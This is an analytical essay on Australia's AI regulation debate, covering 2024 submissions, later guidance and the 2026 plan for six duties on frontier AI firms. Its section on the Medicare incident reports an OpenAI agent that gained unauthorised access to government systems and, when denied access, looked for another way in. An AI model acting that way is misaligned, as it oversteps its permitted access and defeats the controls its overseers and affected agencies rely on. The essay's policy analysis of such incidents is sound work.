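The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* gives the example of a university chatbot that answers questions about policies and procedures. The university thought the chatbot could be high-risk if released to students "out of the box", but not if the same model were used by a few policy staff who understood its limitations. The university also couldn't tell whether the proposal covered only the models or every system built on them, and it warned that treating all such tools as high-risk would stifle local innovation.

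Despite this objection, the university wanted an AI Act and an independent regulator. It asked only that the principles for high-risk AI also apply to general-purpose AI. Ai Group took the other side of this dispute, though it was warier of an AI Act. It found the inclusion of general-purpose models "understandable" given their unforeseeable risks, but wanted clearer indicators because a model can be usable in several industries and still do very little.

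Good Ancestors would presumably agree with the university that the chatbot doesn't need heavy regulation. But the example shows only that this use is low-risk. As with NewCo's chatbot, the underlying model could still be dangerous if other people used it. So it makes sense to regulate the chatbot according to its use and the developer according to what its model can do.

The university thought computing power alone was too crude a measure for deciding where to draw the line for developers. It would also consider the scope of a model's impact and its potential for emergent behaviour. The Human Technology Institute had not reached a view. Good Ancestors' answer is also incomplete, because it hasn't defined its "leading labs".

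### Three remaining disagreements

Most of these organisations accept that existing law has a large role and that duties should depend on risk, but they disagree about three things.

One question is whether guidance for deployers can reduce risks that developers create. The University of Sydney was fairly optimistic. It praised the Voluntary Standard for giving buyers a framework to point to when they choose products, and expected business customers to start asking for certification. Good Ancestors doubts that deployers can learn enough to manage the risks. The Senate inquiry supports this doubt. Amazon, Google and Meta wouldn't fully answer a parliamentary committee's questions about training data, so a small retailer is unlikely to get fuller answers.

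They also disagree about whether existing law suffices. Existing law can do more than its critics sometimes imply. The Human Technology Institute recounts that in 2021 Australia's Information Commissioner found that Clearview AI, an American company, had broken privacy law by scraping biometric information to train its facial recognition tool. The commissioner also held the Australian Federal Police responsible for using the tool. Privacy law therefore applied to both the developer and the deployer, but only after they had breached specific rules. Good Ancestors objects that no comparable rule requires a developer to look for dangerous capabilities before release.

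The last disagreement is about whether Australia can bind foreign companies. The Kingston AI Group told the Senate committee that Australia should hold AI companies to what they say about their products rather than try to regulate an industry based largely overseas. The Human Technology Institute drew a different lesson from Meta, which let Europeans opt out of having their personal data used to train its AI but didn't offer Australians the same choice, because Australian law didn't require it. Foreign companies will evidently change a product when the law in a large enough market requires it. But the Center for Data Innovation reported that regulation had led major companies to delay or withhold their latest models even in Europe, and Australia is a far smaller market.

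The government has since planned mandatory safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Good Ancestors and the Productivity Commission both wanted Australia to stay close to international standards. But Good Ancestors wanted a regulator with the power to enforce them on frontier developers straight away, while the commission first wanted proof that existing law had left a gap.

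## What events since 2024 show about the dispute

Government policy moved towards the Productivity Commission's position in 2025 and away from it in 2026. In October 2025 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The guidance has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. These are also voluntary, and are mainly meant for organisations that use AI, not companies that train frontier models.

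On 25 November 2025 Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, announced the AI Safety Institute, which would make technical assessments, work with other countries on safety and publish research (Ayres 2025). On 2 December the government released its National AI Plan and dropped the mandatory guardrails it had proposed in 2024. The plan's priorities included retraining workers and investing in data centres, according to *Australian govt releases national AI plan* (2025), a Xinhua report. In *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, the department promised "proportionate, targeted" protections and new laws where needed. Much of this is close to the commission's own position.

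Seven months later the government changed course. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in a July 2026 speech that a new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards and that legislation would reach parliament in early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). The law firm White & Case concluded in its *Australian AI Update* that enforceable, AI-specific obligations were coming. At this stage, though, the main commitments concerned data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creative work. Neely (2026) reports in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting, came in a September consultation paper.

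On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. The government defines these as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
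2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. rapidly notify the Australian Government of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of their models
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

This list comes from Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and Reuters. The government has not yet introduced a bill. The bill will have to specify which companies count as frontier developers, what "rapidly" means, and how large the penalties are.

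White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the plan as the government's response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare website. That is only part of the explanation, because Albanese promised legislation in July, before the government learned of the breach in September. The breach more plausibly explains why duties on frontier developers became so prominent in that legislation.

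### The Medicare incident and guidance for deployers

In June 2026 the agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, which is linked to Australia's universal healthcare system, and to three other government systems. Albanese said there was a clear indication that the agent had not obtained anyone's personal details, and called the direct implications minor. OpenAI became aware of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, when it emailed a public inbox. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional and later apologised.

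Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring. Staff could now stop training if a model accessed the internet in a way it was not supposed to, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This suggests that the agent was a model in training, not a product an Australian organisation had bought.

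If so, guidance for deployers could not have helped. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was not using the agent. It had no contract with OpenAI for it and no opportunity to test it or choose a different supplier. The agency could have followed all ten voluntary guardrails and still had the same weakness in its portal. Better website security might have kept the agent out, but guardrail 3 is about securing an organisation's own AI systems.

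The guardrails could have made a difference only if OpenAI had followed them, which it had no obligation to do. OpenAI's new monitoring does roughly what guardrail 5, on human oversight, recommends. The guardrails also did not recommend warning the victim, Services Australia, because guardrail 8 covers only the supply chain and Services Australia was not part of OpenAI's supply chain.

The mandatory guardrails that the government dropped would have had some of the same gaps. They would have required conformity assessment for systems about to go on the market, and a model in training may never get that far. Deployers would have reported incidents to developers. OpenAI might have had to disclose a large training run, so the government could have known that the model existed without knowing what it had done. The incident supports Good Ancestors' view that only developers can manage some risks,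 but is not good evidence that the 2024 proposal would have worked. The charity's later request that developers test for safety during development fits the incident better.

Supporters of guidance for deployers could fairly reply that it was never meant to stop intruders. It can still help a retailer like NewCo catch a biased chatbot, and the events in June are not evidence against that.

Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the incident would have breached the planned duties. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, called the duties a good first step but said that mandatory reporting reveals a breach only after it has happened. He thought the underlying fault lay in permissions. The agent had a vague goal and no firm instruction to stop when a system denied it access, so it looked for another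 way.

Arora wanted developers to document, for every deployed agent, what it may do unsupervised, what needs a human's approval and what it must never do. An agent would have to stop and report back as soon as a system denied it access. Before deploying particularly powerful agents, companies would also have to justify the need for autonomy, much as safety engineers prepare a safety case. The proposal addresses the cause more directly than reporting does. But it would need to cover agents in training too, or it might not apply to a repeat of the June incident. The planned duties on security controls and serious risks might be broad enough to include such limits, if the regulator chose to spell them out.

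A reporting deadline would still have helped a little. OpenAI did not know about the breach until August, so a deadline that started when it found out would have cut some weeks from the roughly three-month delay. To shorten the rest, the company would have had to detect the breach sooner. The government also needs someone ready to act on a report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

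### Whether existing law was enough

In September the government commissioned a rapid review of its arrangements for AI-driven cyber incidents. It accepted all 18 recommendations but has not released the findings, apparently for national security reasons. The recommendations are fairly cautious. One is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Another is that it explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, to give companies less reason to conceal them. The review itself creates no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes.

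The recommendation on criminal law reveals the most about existing law. Under it, officials would consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Albanese did not directly respond when a journalist asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Criminal law often depends on what a person knew or intended, which makes it hard to apply when an AI agent does something that nobody at the company meant it to do. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, said there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

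This looks like a real gap, but it doesn't prove the Productivity Commission wrong, since the Commission preferred to close gaps by amending existing law. A new criminal offence would do that, but it would apply only after harm had occurred.

The Medicare incident also shows a weakness in relying on negligence law for reversible harms, as the commission is willing to do. Very little was lost, so there was little to claim in compensation, even though the same failure could do much more damage elsewhere. A company can have several near misses of this kind before negligence law gives it much reason to change, whereas duties to report incidents and control risks apply even when nobody suffers a loss.

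Other evidence favours existing law. In October 2025 the Treasury reported that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI, according to Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school. This was a setback for Good Ancestors, which had pressed the Treasury's review for reform. But the finding doesn't extend far beyond consumer law, so it has little bearing on Services Australia, which was not a customer with a faulty product.

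Fraser found it hard to reconcile the Treasury's conclusion with the government's decision in July 2026 to make AI consumer risks a priority. He also complained that the government had not explained how its priorities fitted together or who would lead work on them. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists a digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety and consumer protection among those priorities.

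For most organisations that use AI, the government is still relying on changes to existing law, an approach close to the domain-specific option in the proposals paper. The new frontier duties are the main exception. From 10 December 2026, for example, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely worries that obligations introduced one at a time never seem urgent, and that companies will underestimate their total exposure.

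Good Ancestors tried to measure the gap in existing protections in its 2025 *AI Legislation Stress Test*, for which it asked 64 experts about five threats from AI. Depending on the threat, between 78 and 93 per cent rated the government's measures inadequate.

Good Ancestors campaigns for an AI Act, and there is no register of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, so the result depends on whom the organisers reached and who chose to answer. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a survey about its dangers. If experts who were content with the government's measures were half as likely to respond as the others, correcting for this would lower the range to about 64 to 87 per cent, which is still a clear majority on every threat. If they were only a quarter as likely, the lowest figure would fall to about 47 per cent. It would take quite a strong bias to reverse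 the result, but a bias of that size is possible when an advocacy group runs the survey.

The survey is decent evidence that many informed people saw a gap before the Medicare incident, but a bigger problem with using it in this dispute is that it is weak evidence about how to fill that gap. An expert who thinks current measures are inadequate might want an AI Act, amendments to existing laws, or just more money for regulators. The Productivity Commission could accept all the percentages and still recommend starting with existing law. The percentages also don't measure how likely the threats are or what it would cost to reduce them.

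### Whether Australia can bind foreign companies

The planned standards would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). Australia's main leverage is therefore access to its market. In principle, a regulator could penalise a company that sells to Australians for a failure during model training overseas. The regulator would have much less power over a developer with no Australian business, even though that developer's agents could reach an Australian website just as easily.

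How these companies respond to the penalties will show how much the Australian market is worth to them. If fines are small, a company could treat them as a cost of doing business. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough, and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. If the penalties or duties are too heavy, companies might withhold their models from Australia, as the Center for Data Innovation said some had done in Europe.

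Independent evaluation is a harder test because it depends on cooperation. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments and would need access to models, probably including some not yet on sale. A company could pay a fine and still give the institute nothing useful to examine. Evaluations of finished models would also have missed the June incident if the agent was still in training. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people were in the plan and wanted clear capability requirements for model testers.

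Australia might have more leverage over companies that want to train models there. A bipartisan parliamentary committee, set up in August 2026, advised the government in October to let companies train in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to new models. It also wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business's *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper reported in *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* that the committee supported both frontier training in Australia and conditions on the companies that do it. These conditions would not affect companies that train elsewhere. The government also hopes its framework will attract investment, so it may be reluctant to set conditions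 that drive companies away.

Some evidence suggests that large companies will cooperate. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. OpenAI was more forthcoming than Amazon, Google and Meta were with the Senate in 2024. But it offered this support just after a damaging breach, and reporting is probably one of the cheaper duties on the list. The evidence would be stronger if a company agreed to delay a profitable model because an Australian evaluator had found a problem.

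### The six duties and Good Ancestors' proposals

The duties overlap substantially with what Good Ancestors wanted, although some of the closest matches are with its 2025 proposals rather than its 2024 ones.

| Planned duty | Closest proposal in 2024 | Closest proposal in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security controls | No close match | Safeguards on open-weight models that are harder to remove |
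| Managing serious risks | Procedures for identifying and managing foreseeable risks | Safety testing during development |
| Notifying incidents | No close match | No close match |
| Independent evaluation | A public institute that evaluates advanced systems | The same institute, as a technical body and not a regulator |
| Published frameworks | Reform that starts from model cards and responsible scaling policies | A legal duty to publish a safety framework |
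| Updated standards | No close match | A power to require compliance with international standards |

The plan also largely avoids the problem Good Ancestors raised about a single set of guardrails. The six duties apply to frontier companies, so a small business that adapts someone else's chatbot should not need to publish a safety framework. The institute would also evaluate frontier models, so their developers would no longer be the only ones judging them.

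Some of the charity's requests are missing from the six duties. The duties do not expressly require a detailed scorecard for each model or stricter treatment of open-weight models, and they do not make developers bear the cost of harm from their systems. Geoff Webb, another Monash professor, similarly asked the government to clarify that creators and deployers of AI systems are legally responsible for what those systems do.

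The overlap is not evidence that Good Ancestors influenced the plan. The European Union already had extra duties for the riskiest general-purpose models, the Senate committee had recommended an AI Act in 2024, and the Medicare breach gave the government its own reason to act. Rapid notification, the duty that most obviously follows from the breach, is also the one without a close match among the charity's main proposals in either year.
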